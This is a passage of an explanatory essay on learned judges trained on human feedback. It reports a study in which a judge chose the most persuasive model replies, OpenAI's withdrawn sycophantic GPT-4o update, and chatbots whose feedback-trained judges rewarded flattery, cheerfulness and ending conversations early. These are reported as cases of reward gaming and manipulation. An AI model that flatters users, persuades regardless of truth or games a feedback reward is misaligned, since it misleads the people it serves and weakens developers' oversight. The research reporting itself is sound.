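A learned judge can predict what will change people's political opinions, although these are harder to model than moves in a game. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had adults in the UK talk with language models that argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

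The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would be by the end. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this judge chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

Using the judge with two open Llama models moved people's opinions by an additional 2.3 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without the judge. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

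The judge helped commercial models less, with no detectable effect in one experiment and a gain of 0.8 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the judge less to choose from. The selection formula also predicts a smaller gain when replies vary less.

The judge could learn this target because the researchers could measure it directly for tens of thousands of people. It also learned from conversations like those it was later used in, with similar participants, and it only chose between replies the models had written. The researchers did not train a model to maximise the judge's score, so the experiment can't show whether such training would eventually have made the model less persuasive, as it lowered approval of the Reddit summaries.

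A system can persuade people without serving them. The experiment used liberal and conservative positions on the same subjects, and the judge favoured persuasive replies whichever side they supported. If the system had persuaded people equally well of two opposing positions, it couldn't have brought them closer to the truth in both cases.

The judge also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. They made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers found that conversations were generally about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional claim. If that average applies here, the extra claims explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain in persuasion, so the judge must also have selected for other features of the replies.

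With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive. In the first experiment, which didn't use the judge, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a judge that predicts only the change in opinion can't be used to identify them.

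### Feedback from live users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who then received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive response from users.

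OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI was concerned about emotional dependence and effects on mental health. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test involved real people but was a poor check on the new reward, because it too relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. The experts were more likely to notice the problem because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. A few raters with an independent standard can therefore find a problem that many satisfied users miss.

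OpenAI changed several things at once and its account gives no figures, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

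*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test on live users. The developers trained a judge to predict when users would react to a message with "Love", and gave its score more weight in one version of their chatbot than in another. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to the original. Users left more "Love" reactions when the judge had more weight, so its predictions held for real users. The chatbot also became more cheerful in tone, and the version that gave the judge the most weight began to end conversations unnecessarily.

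*CharacterFlywheel* (March 2026) also trained judges on live feedback, and found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. A judge can therefore learn to reward farewells and flattery, and a chatbot trained with it might learn to say goodbye too soon. Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it later for the concrete answer, so the judge scores long answers above useful questions.

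Two other biases came from the context of a reply. The mix of positive and negative ratings differs between uses of the chatbots, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a judge can predict ratings by recognising the use, without assessing the reply. It may also give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed before the latest reply.

None of this was obvious when the developers used the judges only to compare versions of their software. In a small study, the judges produced win rates similar to those of the main learned judge, and their scores rose from one version to the next. After an experiment called V12 failed, the developers decided not to use the judges as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and now use them only as additional scores when ranking possible replies.
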